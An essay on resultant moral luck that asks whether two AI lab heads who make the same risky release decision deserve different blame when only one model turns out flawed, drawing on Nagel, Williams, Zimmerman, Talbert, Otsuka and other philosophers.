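# Resultant Moral Luck in Judging the Leaders Who Make Risky AI Decisions

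## The same decision, a different outcome, a different verdict

Moral luck occurs when a correct moral judgement of a person depends on something beyond that person's control. Resultant moral luck concerns outcomes. If two people make the same choice from the same motives and on the same information, but one choice ends well and the other in disaster, onlookers blame the second person far more. Whether they are right to do so is an old question, which Crisp, in *Moral Luck and Equality of Moral Opportunity*, credits the medieval philosopher Abelard with recognising in full. The modern debate goes back to a 1976 symposium between the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. Williams coined the phrase "moral luck" and, in a postscript, *Moral luck* (1995), recalled expecting it to sound like an oxymoron, because part of the point of morality, as most people conceive it, is to provide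 shelter against luck. The question matters for anyone who has to judge a risky decision by the head of an AI company, a minister or a regulator, because they often already know how the decision turned out.

### Two labs

Suppose two AI labs, A and B, have each finished training a new model. Each can release its model now or test it for six more months. Leaving aside the risk of a hidden flaw, releasing now is worth 10 units and waiting is worth 6, because delay loses some of the benefit. (A unit is a common measure of good and harm, however those are defined.) Given all the evidence each lab has, there is a 2% chance that its model has a hidden flaw that would cause 1,000 units of harm if the lab released it now. Six more months of testing would catch nine in ten such flaws, and the lab would fix those before release.

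Both labs release now. The two heads have the same motives, have seen equally reassuring test results and have considered the question equally carefully. A's model turns out to be sound, but B's has the flaw, and the harm follows.

The head of B would probably face hearings, lawsuits and the end of a career, while the head of A would give interviews about having had the nerve to ship. Yet nobody could have told the two decisions apart before release.

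Crisp describes a similar case, adapted from Nagel, in which two drivers fail to notice a red light through culpable inattention. One kills a pedestrian, while the other hits nobody, but only because nobody was crossing. Most people would blame the first driver much more, and would expect that driver to feel wracked with guilt and the other to feel a twinge of guilt mixed with relief. Unlike the description of A and B, which leaves open whether releasing now was wrong at all, this case stipulates that both drivers are at fault. Anyone judging the labs therefore has to settle both whether the decision was bad and whether its result may change the blame for it.

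### The Control Principle

The harsher treatment of B looks unfair under the Control Principle, which most people accept as soon as they hear it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines it as the principle that we may assess people morally only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. Everyday reactions seem to support it. If a woman steps on your toes and you then learn that somebody pushed her, you no longer want to blame her. A corollary is that we ought not to assess two people differently if the only other differences between them are due to factors beyond their control.

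The head of B could have waited, and waiting would very probably have prevented the harm, so the disaster was not entirely beyond B's control. But the head of A could have waited too. The only difference between them was which model had the flaw, and neither of them controlled that. Under the corollary, then, they deserve the same verdict, though not necessarily a lenient one. A judge who blames B more than A violates the Control Principle, but a judge who condemns both for recklessness respects it as fully as one who condemns neither.

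Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) distinguishes thinking it bad that something happened from judging a person bad for having done it. Only the judgement of the person seems to be undermined when that person lacked control. We can therefore say consistently that B's release was a calamity and A's was not. The problem arises when we judge the head of B more harshly because of the calamity.

Adam Smith had described the conflict two centuries earlier, in a passage that both Nagel and Crisp quote. Smith held that praise and blame must ultimately belong to the intention behind an action, because the action's consequences depend on fortune. Everyone agrees with this maxim in general terms, he observed, but in particular cases the actual consequences still greatly affect how people feel about the merit of what someone did. Kant accepted the maxim without reservation, writing that a good will that achieved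 nothing would still sparkle like a jewel.

Outcomes are only one of the places where luck gets in, and Nagel distinguishes four. Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out, given the same choice, motive and information. Circumstantial luck is luck in the problems and situations a person faces, as with the concentration-camp officer who might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Constitutive luck is luck in the kind of person one is, in one's inclinations, capacities and temperament. Causal luck is luck in how earlier circumstances determine what one does, which is the old problem of free will under another name. (Nagel did not name all four; the label "resultant", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, comes from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman.)

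Real AI leaders differ in all these respects. One may face a hard release decision only because a rival moved first, and another may be rash by nature. In the example, A and B differ only in resultant luck, so any difference in the verdict must come from that luck.

### Nagel: blame that waits for the outcome

Nagel works up from small faults to great political choices, starting with a truck driver who runs over a child. If the driver is entirely without fault, he will feel terrible about his part in the event, but he has nothing to blame himself for, and Nagel does not count this as moral bad luck. If the driver had failed to have his brakes checked recently, and this negligence contributed to the death, he will blame himself for the death. He would have blamed himself only slightly for the same negligence if no child had run out, and he had no control over whether one did.

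The same thing happens with more serious faults. A drunk driver who swerves on to an empty pavement commits a far lesser offence than one who swerves into a group of pedestrians, though both are equally reckless. Attempted murder carries a lower penalty than murder, even when the victim survived only because of a bullet-proof vest or a bird that flew into the path of the bullet.

From cases of negligence and attempt Nagel draws a pattern. Overall culpability seems to correspond to the product of the fault in the agent's mind and the seriousness of the outcome:

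culpability = fault × seriousness of the outcome

A person who is not at fault is not culpable, however bad the result, which fits the blameless truck driver. If two people are equally at fault, the one with the worse outcome carries more blame. Under this pattern, the verdict on the heads of the labs depends heavily on whether releasing now was a fault. If it was not, the head of B is as innocent as the head of A. If it was even a small fault, a harm of 1,000 units greatly increases the blame for it.

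The formula is only a rough description. Applied literally, it would mean that the head of A deserves no blame, because a sound model does no harm and anything multiplied by zero is zero. Yet Nagel's careless driver deserves a little blame even on an empty road. Nagel offers the product as a description of how people judge, not as a recommendation. He remarks that holding people responsible for results is akin to strict liability (liability without regard to fault), which may have its uses in law but seems irrational as a moral position.

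Political decisions under uncertainty fit the formula less well. Nagel gives three main examples. In 1938 the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain signed the Munich agreement, which gave Hitler the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia. If Hitler had died of a heart attack after occupying it, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, but the agreement would not be the great moral disaster that made him notorious. In 1825 the Decembrists persuaded Russian troops to revolt against Tsar Nicholas I. If they had overthrown him and set up a constitutional regime, they would be heroes, but they failed and bore some responsibility for the terrible punishment of the soldiers who had followed them. If the American Revolution had ended in bloody failure and harsher repression, Jefferson, Franklin and Washington would still have made a noble attempt, but they would have had to blame themselves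 for their part in their compatriots' suffering. Nagel adds that peaceful efforts at reform might eventually have succeeded.

In the Decembrists' case, the outcome can turn blame into praise, not just change the amount of blame. Multiplying a fixed amount of fault by a greater or smaller harm cannot do that, since the result is always some amount of fault. Nagel notices this mismatch but does not resolve it. He explains such cases by saying that how things turn out settles what the person has done. He denies that any decision, given what people knew at the time, could make reproach inappropriate whatever happened next, though he grants that it is tempting to think one must be possible. One can assess the decision by what its makers could have known, but for Nagel that assessment does not fully settle how to judge them.

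A decision to release a model can fall into either group of cases. A lab that skipped a routine test resembles the driver who didn't check his brakes. A lab that weighed a real benefit against a known risk, and took the risk, looks more like the Decembrists, and in that case the result may decide whether its leader is remembered as bold or reckless. Which comparison fits depends on facts about the decision that we can't learn from the outcome.

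Nagel argues that judgements of this kind are more than passing reactions to success or disaster, because anyone can state them beforehand. Someone who has left a baby in the bath with the water running knows, while rushing upstairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it has not. Someone who launches a violent revolution likewise knows which verdict will go with failure and which with success. The later judgement follows from a hypothetical one that the agent and other people could already have made. In the same way, a critic could have written down two verdicts on the head of B the day before release, one for a sound model and one for a flawed one. This does not show that the difference between the verdicts is fair, because one can also announce an unfair rule in advance.

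Nagel also holds that some actions are so bad in themselves, or so risky, that no result can justify them. If a 2% chance of 1,000 units of harm is a risk of that kind, the model's soundness is no defence for the head of A, who was lucky only in having hurt nobody. But Nagel gives no threshold for such risks and no way of finding one, so a judge who wants to invoke this limit has to argue for it on other grounds.

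Nagel considers treating all these cases as counterexamples and giving up the Control Principle, but he refuses. He thinks the principle is more than a generalisation from a few clear cases, because when people notice a new way in which somebody lacked control, they find it harder to keep blaming that person. But anyone who applies the principle consistently has almost nothing left to judge, since temperament, circumstances and the causes of the will are also matters of luck, and the area of genuine agency seems to shrink "to an extensionless point". He concludes that in a sense the problem has no solution. Other philosophers have been less resigned. Some deny that luck ever alters blame, and others accept that it does. If Nagel is right, ordinary moral thinking makes us want both to treat A and B alike and to blame B more, and neither reaction is a mistake that closer attention would correct.

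### Williams: a choice that only success can justify

Williams's essay, reproduced in its 1981 version on the website Information Philosopher, starts instead with a painter who turns away from people with pressing claims on him to live a life in which he can really paint. Williams calls him Gauguin but does not claim to follow the historical facts. *Gauguin's lucky escape* (Lang 2018) gives the usual reading, in which he abandons his family and goes to Tahiti. Gauguin cares about the claims he is neglecting, and he cannot know whether he will turn out to have the gift. Williams holds that only success can justify such a choice. Success would give Gauguin some grounds for thinking that he was justified, and he would have none if he failed.

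Williams considers three moral rules that might have justified Gauguin's choice in advance. A rule that excuses great artists is no help, because nobody can yet know whether Gauguin is one. A rule that excuses people who are convinced that they are great artists rewards obstinacy and self-delusion. Requiring the conviction to be reasonable is, if anything, worse, because Gauguin could hardly establish that by consulting professors of art.

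A lab head has more to go on beforehand than Gauguin did. Tests, earlier releases and outside experts can all give some evidence about whether a model is sound, and the 2% in the example represents an estimate that such evidence might support. The argument for waiting until the outcome to judge whether a decision was justified depends on having no such evidence, so it is weaker for a lab head than for Gauguin.

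How a failure counts against Gauguin depends on its cause. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stops him from ever painting again, his choice was for nothing, but it hasn't been shown to be mistaken. Williams calls this kind of luck, which comes from outside the project, extrinsic. If he reaches Tahiti, paints for years and proves to have no real talent, the failure is intrinsic, and it leaves him positively unjustified. Nearly all the intrinsic luck in Gauguin's project concerns what he himself is like, but in more typical cases some of it lies in other people or things. When Tolstoy's Anna Karenina leaves her husband and son for Vronsky, her success depends on him as well as on her. His accidental death would end her project through extrinsic bad luck, whereas his suicide would be an intrinsic failure.

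B's disaster is intrinsic in this sense because releasing the model when B did was a bet that it was sound, and it was not. If an earthquake had destroyed B's data centre in the week of the release, the project would also have failed, but nobody would have learned that the bet was bad.

Williams limits this kind of justification in two ways that matter to a lab head who hopes to be vindicated by history. First, success justifies Gauguin's choice only from his own standpoint, which that success has shaped. The people he abandoned may still have good reason to complain. Second, Williams remarks in passing that a trustee is not entitled to gamble with children's money, even if the children would get all the winnings, and that success does not even begin to remove the objection. Most of the harm from a flawed model would presumably fall on people outside the lab who never agreed to the risk.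 In that respect, the head of A is more like the trustee than like Gauguin, so Williams's essay offers the head of A less support than the Gauguin example suggests.

The essay also introduced the idea of agent-regret, the regret a person feels about having caused something, even without fault. Williams's example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from any spectator, including one sitting next to him in the cab. Other people will rightly try to comfort him by moving him towards the spectator's position, but they would have doubts about a driver who got there too easily. Agent-regret is also expressed differently from a spectator's regret, above all in the wish to make some kind of amends. Williams suggests that if the driver's unease would go away on hearing that an insurer had paid the victim, he regards the accident only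 from outside. People can certainly take this outside view of their own actions. *Bernard Williams on Regarding One's Own Action Purely Externally* (Wojtowicz, 2018) explains it by what the person identifies with or, alternatively, what the person cares about.

The lorry driver case is a reason not to read too much into remorse when judging B. The head of B may be in anguish and want to make amends without having decided badly. Nor would feeling nothing show that the decision was sound.

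### Two questions about luck

Lang distinguishes Williams's argument from Nagel's, which readers often run together and which appeared under the same title in the same symposium. Nagel's central cases concern how much blame a person deserves. Both drunk drivers are blameworthy, and the puzzle is why the one who kills should be more so. Williams asks whether luck can put someone partly beyond ordinary moral assessment, so that success provides a basis for justifying a person whom morality would otherwise simply condemn.

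Applied to the labs, Nagel's question is whether the head of B deserves more blame than the head of A for the same decision. Williams's question is whether the sound model justified A's decision or merely spared A the consequences of an unjustified one. A judge can answer these questions separately, and can consistently hold that a good result never justifies a reckless release and that a bad result makes one more blameworthy.

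Nagel did not think Gauguin's case showed that morality is subject to luck. If success does not let Gauguin justify himself to others but still determines his deepest feelings about what he did, Nagel argued, that shows only that those feelings need not be moral. A moral verdict would have to pass Nagel's test of being statable beforehand. Gauguin would have to be able to say, on leaving, that success will justify him if he becomes a great painter and that the act will be unforgivable if he does not. Williams replied that people who have been wronged may properly refuse a justification that the rest of us accept, as often happens in politics, so their complaints alone do not prove that the justification is not a moral one. But he was willing to give up the word "moral" for it, since he was, by his own account, more sceptical than Nagel about our moral conceptions in general.

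### Judging before and judging after

The point in time from which one judges is central to both essays. Judging a decision ex ante means considering only what its makers knew, or could have known, when they made it; judging it ex post means also considering what happened afterwards. On what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the standard picture, whether Gauguin chose rationally depends on ex ante questions: what he had reason to believe about the fate of his family, what signs he had of talent, and whether he had grounds to think that the South Seas would help. Even philosophers who look beyond the agent's own evidence typically consider how things were likely to turn out, not how they did.

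The two kinds of judgement can conflict in either direction. Writers on moral luck mostly discuss decisions that ended badly, but *Ex-post right, ex-ante wrong* (2014), an article in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, considers a doctor whose treatment harmed a patient. The treatment counted as negligent when she gave it, but by the time of the trial medical opinion has come to regard it as reasonable. The article argues that she should still be liable. Courts see the opposite case much more often, in which a product that was reasonable by the knowledge of its day looks unreasonable by the time of the trial, and its maker is not liable. In these legal cases, knowledge about the conduct has changed. With the labs, the new information is a fact about one particular model, but anyone judging the decision faces the same choice about whether to use it.

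A judge who has to reach a verdict on A and B can choose among three rival standards.

Under the expected-effects standard, the verdict on a decision depends on how its average result compares with that of an alternative, given the evidence available at the time. A and B had the same evidence and the same alternative, so they receive the same verdict.

Under the counterfactual standard, we compare what happened with what would have happened in the same case under an alternative. This ex post comparison can yield different verdicts on A and B because one model had the flaw and the other did not.

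Under the reasoning standard, we judge decision-makers by how well they gathered evidence, weighed it and acted on it. The two heads reasoned alike, so they get the same verdict, but we cannot tell from the figures alone whether they reasoned well.

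## Deciding whether the outcome may change the blame

After applying any of the three standards, a judge may still not know whether the harm should affect the blame. Suppose both heads were at fault, even if only slightly, for releasing now. The judge must then decide whether to blame the head of B more because B's release ended in disaster. *Drawing a Line* (Demirtas, 2025) describes the most popular position as one that rejects resultant moral luck but accepts that other kinds of luck, such as luck in one's circumstances, can affect blame. Philosophers disagree about whether that position is consistent.

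### Being to blame for more

In his 2002 defence of equal blame, Michael Zimmerman compares two men. George shoots at Henry and kills him. Georg shoots at Henrik with the same intention but, by luck, fails to kill him. Zimmerman concedes that George is responsible for a death and Georg is not, which he calls a difference in the scope of their responsibility. But he argues that their degree of responsibility, meaning how blameworthy they are, is the same, because Georg would freely have killed Henrik but for something outside his control. Khoury, in *Moral Luck*, quotes Zimmerman's summary: "degree of responsibility counts for everything, scope for nothing".

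On this view, the head of B is to blame for a release and for 1,000 units of harm, while the head of A is to blame only for a release. The head of B is to blame for more, but the judge has no reason to condemn that person more severely.

Hartman argues in *Accepting Moral Luck* that a longer list of wrongs does mean more blame, using a distinction between moral record and moral worth that he takes from John Greco. A person's moral record consists of the actual traits, actions and consequences for which that person deserves praise or blame. Moral worth is a matter of being a good or bad person, and depends on what someone freely does and would freely do in a broad range of situations. Two equally reckless drivers have the same moral worth even if only one of them kills a pedestrian, but the one who kills has the worse record. Hartman thinks that people who call the drivers equally blameworthy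 confuse worth with record, wrongly inferring that neither driver is more to blame from the fact that neither is a worse person.

In *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes*, Talbert (2024) objects that Hartman, who takes blame to consist of emotions such as resentment, does not explain why a worse record makes more resentment appropriate. Talbert also separates two senses in which someone can be "blameworthy for" an outcome. In the weak sense, the outcome came about through something that already made the person blameworthy, such as a malicious intention. In the strong sense, the outcome itself makes the person deserve more blame. Talbert accepts that people can be blameworthy for outcomes only in the weak sense. The people whom B's model harmed can therefore properly blame the head of B for what happened to them, but it does not follow that the head of B deserves more blame than the head of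 A.

Even Zimmerman's concession about scope is controversial. Khoury has argued elsewhere that people are responsible only for what they will, not for the results. Rolffs (2023), in *Resultant moral luck and the scope of moral responsibility*, rejects both accounts and develops a third. A judge who only wants to know how much to blame each head doesn't need to settle this dispute, because Zimmerman and Khoury agree that the two heads are equally to blame.

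### Outcomes as evidence

If outcomes make no difference to what people deserve, there must be another reason why nearly everyone reacts to them so strongly. Norvin Richards and several others have suggested that outcomes are evidence of a person's intentions and commitment. Nelkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of murderers. We rarely know exactly what somebody intended or how committed they were, and a successful killing is some evidence of a serious and fully formed plan. If we knew that the successful and unsuccessful murderers had identical intentions and commitment, we would stop treating them differently.

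The same reasoning works for carelessness. Suppose a judge doesn't know how a lab reached its decision, but knows that half of all labs are careful and half are careless. Suppose also that 2% of careful labs and 8% of careless ones release a flawed model that causes a disaster. Among 100 labs of each kind, we would expect two disasters from careful labs and eight from careless ones. A judge who learns that a lab has caused a disaster should therefore raise the probability that it was careless from 50% to 80%. This is a good reason to suspect B as long as the judge doesn't know what the lab did. Once the judge knows that the heads of A and B decided in the same way, the disaster is no longer evidence of any difference between them.

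Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery are evidence against the objection that people still blame the unlucky person more even when told that everything else was equal. The results suggest that this is less common than philosophers assumed, at least when people compare the two cases side by side. The argument also doesn't require us to treat everyone alike in practice. Richards distinguishes what a person deserves from how others may justifiably treat that person, given how little they know. A jury can be right to acquit a guilty defendant for lack of evidence, though the defendant is still guilty. An investigator with little information may likewise be right to look harder at B than at A.

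Rosebury (1995) argues in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"* that good intentions are not enough, because responsibility includes a duty to seek out relevant knowledge and use it. Someone who drives through a city at eighty miles an hour after dark is culpable even if they sincerely intend to hit nobody. The higher the stakes, the more it takes to make a reasonable effort to foresee the consequences, and that effort includes allowing for one's own fallibility and vested interests. Rosebury holds that we should judge an act by the knowledge available at the time, and should not blame someone who acted as they ought to have on that evidence. With 1,000 units of harm at stake, the heads of A and B both had a demanding duty to inquire, and it was equally demanding for both because it depended on what might happen rather than on what did.

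Rosebury also returns to Nagel's case of the baby left in the bath. He describes the fatal case as "negligence multiplied by disaster" and the harmless one as negligence multiplied by nothing much. He uses this formula, which resembles Nagel's formula for culpability, to explain the parent's emotions. Horror at the death and self-reproach for the negligence intensify each other until they are hard to tell apart. A parent whose baby survives has just as much reason for self-reproach but doesn't feel that horror. If Rosebury is right, the judge should expect to feel much more strongly about B than about A, and should not treat the strength of the feeling as a measure of the fault.

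### The coach and the assassins

These arguments explain away the habit of blaming by results. In a 2019 paper, David Enoch gives a positive reason to think that moral judgement can ignore results. When a basketball coach chooses who will take the last shot of a tied game, we can assess how rational her choice was from the probabilities available to her, whether or not the ball goes in. At least one kind of evaluation therefore ignores luck in results, and Enoch infers that moral evaluation could do so too.

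He argues that it probably is by asking what we want moral evaluation for. He suggests that we want it partly to predict how people will act, and that how well a person chose in their circumstances is a better guide to their future conduct than how things turned out. On this reasoning, a board deciding whom to trust with the next release would learn the same thing from both heads' decisions.

Nelkin notes that people often do predict from past outcomes, rationally or not. Others who ask what blame is for have concluded that results matter. Williams, who thinks only success can justify Gauguin's choice, would deny that rational choice is as free from luck as the coach's case suggests. Nelkin replies that the parallel has force even without the claim about prediction, because anyone who thinks morality differs from rationality in this respect needs to give a reason. One possible reason is that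 the coach's bad luck loses a game, whereas B's injures people who had no part in the decision. But A exposed people to the same risk without asking them, so the difference between basketball and releasing a model is not by itself a reason to judge A and B differently.

Talbert takes blame to be a moralised anger, such as resentment. This anger is fitting only as a response to a moral affront, which is roughly a failure to show other people the regard they are due. He counts malice and indifference as affronts, but not a bad outcome or the fact that someone caused it. He supports this with puzzle cases about causation that Sara Bernstein and Carolina Sartorio devised to show that a person's share in causing an outcome does affect their responsibility.

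In Bernstein's case *Victim*, two assassins shoot a man who would have died from either bullet. In *Hardy Victim*, the man is so tough that it takes both bullets to kill him. Bernstein holds that an agent's responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to their causal contribution, and which assassins contributed more depends on one's theory of causation. If causation is a transfer of energy from cause to effect, those in *Victim* contributed more, because each supplied enough energy to kill, while each assassin in *Hardy Victim* supplied only part of what was needed. If contribution depends on whether the man would have died without that assassin's shot, those in *Hardy Victim* contributed more, because either of them could have saved him by not firing.

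Bernstein and Sartorio both accept that a person's responsibility can depend on how many others join in, but they differ over which arrangement reduces it. Bernstein imagines a hundred assassins who each press a button, any one of which would kill the victim, and she expects readers to feel that their number lessens the responsibility of each. Sartorio imagines three people who press buttons to set off an explosion. If the explosion requires all three buttons, each person seems to her much less responsible than somebody who triggers it alone. If any one button is enough, each is as responsible as the lone agent.

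Talbert grants that we may need a theory of causation to work out what each assassin is responsible for, but he finds it implausible that we need one to work out how much to blame them. Suppose we know everything about the assassins' motives, intentions and attitudes to their work, and are unsure only which of the two theories of causation is right. If we then come to favour the energy theory, we learn nothing that should make us resent either pair more or less. In Nelkin's reconstruction, the next step is that an outcome could affect blame only through the agent's causal connection to it, so if the size of that connection is irrelevant to blame, the outcome is irrelevant too.

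Suppose the flaw in B's model did harm only because a customer had also switched off a filter, or another lab released a model in the same week that would have caused the same harm anyway. Lawyers might spend years on how much of the damage B caused. If Talbert is right, the judge can decide how blameworthy the head of B is from what the head of B knew, intended and cared about, without waiting for the lawyers.

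Talbert also answers Gerald Lang, who defended outcome-dependent blame in his 2021 book *Strokes of Luck*. Two malicious people, Dylan and Akira, each press a button at random, knowing only that it will injure someone. Dylan's button kills ten people and Akira's breaks one person's arm. Lang argues that the results determine, in retrospect, how bad each intention was, so Dylan's was worse and Dylan is more to blame. Talbert agrees that Dylan's intention is more regrettable, given what it led to. But he denies that the ten deaths can show that Dylan cared less about others than Akira did, since both were willing to press either button. His reply seems right, and it applies at least as strongly to the heads of the labs, who did not want to harm anybody.

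### Guilt, resentment and gambling

The legal philosopher Michael Moore disagrees. We resent people who cause harm more than people who merely risk it, and we feel guiltier when we have caused harm ourselves. When we face a decision, we feel that its consequences will affect the moral quality of our choice. Moore argues that the simplest explanation of these reactions is also the best one, namely that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. By this argument, the anger at the head of B reflects a real difference in blameworthiness.

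The strength of this explanation depends on how it compares with the rivals that Richards, Rosebury and the experimenters have offered. Moore's second argument is against the Control Principle itself. He suggests that when we say luck should not affect blame, we usually have in mind freakish events, not everything outside a person's control. If a gunman hits his target, we don't call him lucky merely because no hurricane-force wind blew the bullet aside. He was in control of the killing in the ordinary sense, even though he had no control over the weather.

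B's disaster does not look freakish in this sense. A 2% chance is small, but the six months of extra testing were meant to reduce the danger of a hidden flaw. A disaster would be freakish if an earthquake turned a harmless system into a lethal one. So Moore's distinction would allow the judge to hold the disaster against the head of B. The usual reply is that one can accept this distinction and keep the Control Principle, because freakishness and lack of control may be separate excuses.

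Michael Otsuka proposes replacing the principle with one that suits risky decisions better. He holds that people are blameworthy only if they had enough control to avoid being blameworthy at all. Once they give up that control by knowingly taking a wrongful risk, how much blame they deserve can depend on how the risk turns out. He borrows Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck, which is the result of a gamble one could have declined, and brute luck, which is not. A careful driver who hits a dog has bad brute luck and is blameless, but a reckless driver who hits one has bad option luck and is more to blame than a reckless driver who gets home without incident.

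The head of B could have declined the gamble by waiting. Waiting would still have left a 0.2% chance of disaster, because the tests would have missed one flaw in ten. But if care required only six months of testing, a disaster after that would have been brute luck, and nobody would have been to blame for it.

Özbe (2026), in *Moral Luck, Blameworthiness and mens rea*, defends a related view that treats intended harm and risk-taking differently. On this view, an assassin who misses is as blameworthy as one who succeeds. Two people who text while driving both take a moral risk, because each becomes more blameworthy if they hurt someone. If only one of them does, that driver is more to blame. Lab heads who release a model too early are more like the drivers than the assassins, so this is perhaps the most direct argument for blaming the head of B more.

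The gambling picture does not establish that the stake includes blame. Everybody agrees that B's head gambled with other people's safety. A defender of equal blame can say that B's head lost a good name, a career and peace of mind in the gamble, and is responsible for more as a result, but is not more blameworthy. Otsuka points out that the owner of the dead dog would reasonably be more resentful than the owner of the dog that escaped. Nelkin answers that the greater resentment is understandable but not justified. The two sides are by then mostly reporting different intuitions about the same case.

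Berman (2021), in *Blameworthiness, Desert, and Luck*, suggests that the dispute combines two questions, one about blameworthiness and one about desert. He treats blameworthiness as liability to blame, which removes a bar to treatment that would otherwise be impermissible, whereas deserving blame is a positive reason for being blamed. Berman holds that results don't affect whether a person is liable to blame but do affect how much blame the person deserves and how severe it should be. The judge could then find the heads of A and B equally liable and still censure the head of B more harshly. Many people would want to reach that verdict, and Berman's distinction gives it a clear structure. Anyone persuaded by Talbert will resist the claim about desert, however, because if harm adds nothing to the affront, it is hard to see why it should add to the severity of the response.

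### Taking responsibility without greater fault

Suppose the head of B reads Zimmerman and tells the victims, accurately, that the head of A made the same choice. Most people would find this appalling. Margaret Urban Walker's defence of moral luck draws on reactions of this kind. She argues that the Control Principle suits imaginary "pure" agents, whose responsibilities end where their control ends, and that we would not want to live among them. Nobody could depend on them to do their share of caring, healing and cleaning up, since much of what needs doing is nobody's fault. She says human responsibilities "outrun control", and that people who accept this show virtues, such as dependability, that pure agents would lack.

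Walker makes a good case that the head of B should stay and help, but it is less clear that this duty requires greater blame. A person can have a duty to repair harm without having been at fault, and those who deny resultant luck can also hold that people have a duty to minimise risk beforehand. Talbert himself thinks it reasonable that someone whose malice led to harm should bear the cost of compensating the victim, even if someone equally malicious avoids it by luck.

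Susan Wolf's intermediate position relies on this gap. She describes a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences, including consequences for which one is not, strictly speaking, responsible. Like generosity, it involves a willingness to give more than justice requires. The head of B would show this virtue by treating the disaster as theirs to deal with, and we could think badly of them if they did not. The judge could still hold that the two heads were equally at fault when they made their decisions.

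Darren Domsky objects that Wolf has described only part of what people think. We do want those who cause harm to blame themselves more, but we also judge that they *are* more blameworthy, and the virtue Wolf describes does not explain that judgement. Moore argues that once we admit that greater self-blame is appropriate after greater harm, we have no good reason to deny that the person is more to blame.

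Domsky's point is fair, but it shows only that Wolf's view needs support from the argument about evidence. We can answer Moore's objection by looking at why self-reproach is appropriate. Rosebury says that a morally mature person in the place of Williams's lorry driver would suspect that he had been negligent in some way he had not yet noticed, and would distrust his own wish to be cleared. Other people, who do not share that interest, can examine what happened and reassure him. For the same reason, the head of B ought to be slow to accept an acquittal. So it can be right for the head of B to feel worse than the evidence warrants, even though it would be wrong for the judge to turn that feeling into a finding.

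### Whether circumstances and character go too

A judge who disregards the outcome because nobody controlled it faces a difficulty, since the heads of A and B did not control their circumstances either. They happened to be running laboratories when a release could do enormous harm. Suppose C approved the same release on the same evidence, but a fire destroyed the model the night before it was due out. Suppose also that D ran a lab ten years earlier, when no model could have done such damage, and would have made the same choice given the opportunity. If the judge disregards the disaster because nobody controlled it, it seems that the judge should also disregard the fire that stopped C's release and the date when D ran a lab.

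Zimmerman accepts this. In another version of his example, Georg never shoots, perhaps because he is too timid, too thick-skinned to mind Henrik's insults, or too deaf to hear them. If he would freely have shot Henrik without that feature, he is as blameworthy as George, although there is nothing he is to blame *for*. Zimmerman makes an exception only for features so essential to Georg that he would not be Georg without them, and admits that it may therefore be impossible to eliminate luck entirely. On this view, C and D would be as blameworthy as A and B. Khoury points out that almost everyone else would be too, since for nearly any terrible act there are some circumstances in which a given person would freely have done it. The same reasoning also makes almost everyone highly praiseworthy.

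Hanna (2012), in *Moral Luck Defended*, gives two counterexamples. Jenny lives in an isolated, idyllic society, so she has never developed the traits that would help her resist tyranny. She would collaborate under conditions like those of Nazi Germany. Hanna denies that this makes her as culpable as an actual collaborator, because such conditions are too remote from her life. Jimmy has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he avoids doing so. It seems absurd to treat him as though he had broken his promise when he has organised his life around keeping it.

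Zimmerman's supporters might say that what a person would do counts only when they have no control over whether they face the temptation. Hanna replies that Jimmy would then become as culpable as a promise-breaker on the day the restaurant closed, because he could no longer choose whether to drive past it while it was open. His blame would depend on somebody else's business decision, which is the sort of luck the theory was supposed to remove.

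Jimmy's counterpart in the AI case would be a lab head who knows they would release too early under pressure from a rival, and who therefore gives an outside reviewer the power to block releases. Without the reviewer, the lab head would have done what A and B did. But blaming this person as much as A or B would ignore the most responsible thing that any of these people has done. The counterexamples are persuasive, so at least some luck in circumstances does affect blame.

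Hartman uses that result to argue that outcomes can affect blame. He imagines three assassins with the same plan. Sneezy has a sneezing fit at the crucial moment and cannot shoot. Off-Target shoots, but the bullet hits a bird. Bullseye shoots and kills his target. Hartman holds that Off-Target is more blameworthy than Sneezy, although only luck prevented Sneezy from shooting. Off-Target and Bullseye differ in a very similar way, since they too have nearly identical mental states and are separated by luck. Hartman takes this as evidence by analogy that Bullseye is more blameworthy than Off-Target. He considers this argument better than Moore's claim that "luck is luck", which he thinks merely restates what Moore needs to prove.

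The argument is only as strong as its first comparison. Nelkin sees no difference in blame between Sneezy and Off-Target, who both intended to kill and tried to do so. Circumstances clearly matter only in cases like that of Jenny, who differs from a real collaborator in what she has actually thought, intended and done. Bullseye and Off-Target do not differ in that way. Eduardo Rivera-López defends the same position for another reason. He argues that we have to accept luck in circumstances to hold anybody responsible for anything, but that we need not accept luck in results.

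By this reasoning C belongs with A and B, since C had made the decision and only the fire intervened. D does not, because D never made such a decision. A judge can draw this line without appealing to control. Rosebury judges an act by what the agent knew, and Talbert judges the regard for others shown in the agent's actual motives and intentions. Both approaches exclude the disaster, and neither requires us to blame people for what they would have done in other circumstances. The slope is a serious problem for Zimmerman, who excludes outcomes because agents don't control them, but much less of one for Rosebury and Talbert.

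It may still seem unfair that A and B had to face a test that D escaped. Philip Swenson, developing an idea of Crisp's, argues that it need not be. Alice comes across a drowning child and Claire, out walking by the same river, does not. Suppose Alice has a 90% chance of making the rescue, for which she would deserve 10 units of praise, and would deserve 90 units of blame if she did not. Before she acts, her expected desert is

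0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0

which is the same as Claire's. Running a lab at a dangerous moment could be a fair gamble in the same sense, with credit available for choosing well. Nelkin doubts that this covers every case, because people can become blameworthy without making any choice, for instance by never thinking of something they should have thought of. A lab head who never considered further testing would be in that position. Hanna's answer to the complaint is simpler. He sees no reason to assume that opportunities to distinguish or disgrace oneself are things that ought to be shared out fairly in the first place.

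### What both sides can accept

When the judge knows that two decisions were alike, the case for equal blame is stronger than the case for letting the outcome change the blame. Talbert asks what the resulting harm adds to the wrong a person did to others by taking the risk, and no one has yet given a convincing answer. Most of the reactions that favour outcome-dependent blame also have other explanations. But Otsuka and Özbe show that a reasonable judge could disagree, particularly about people who knowingly risked the safety of others.

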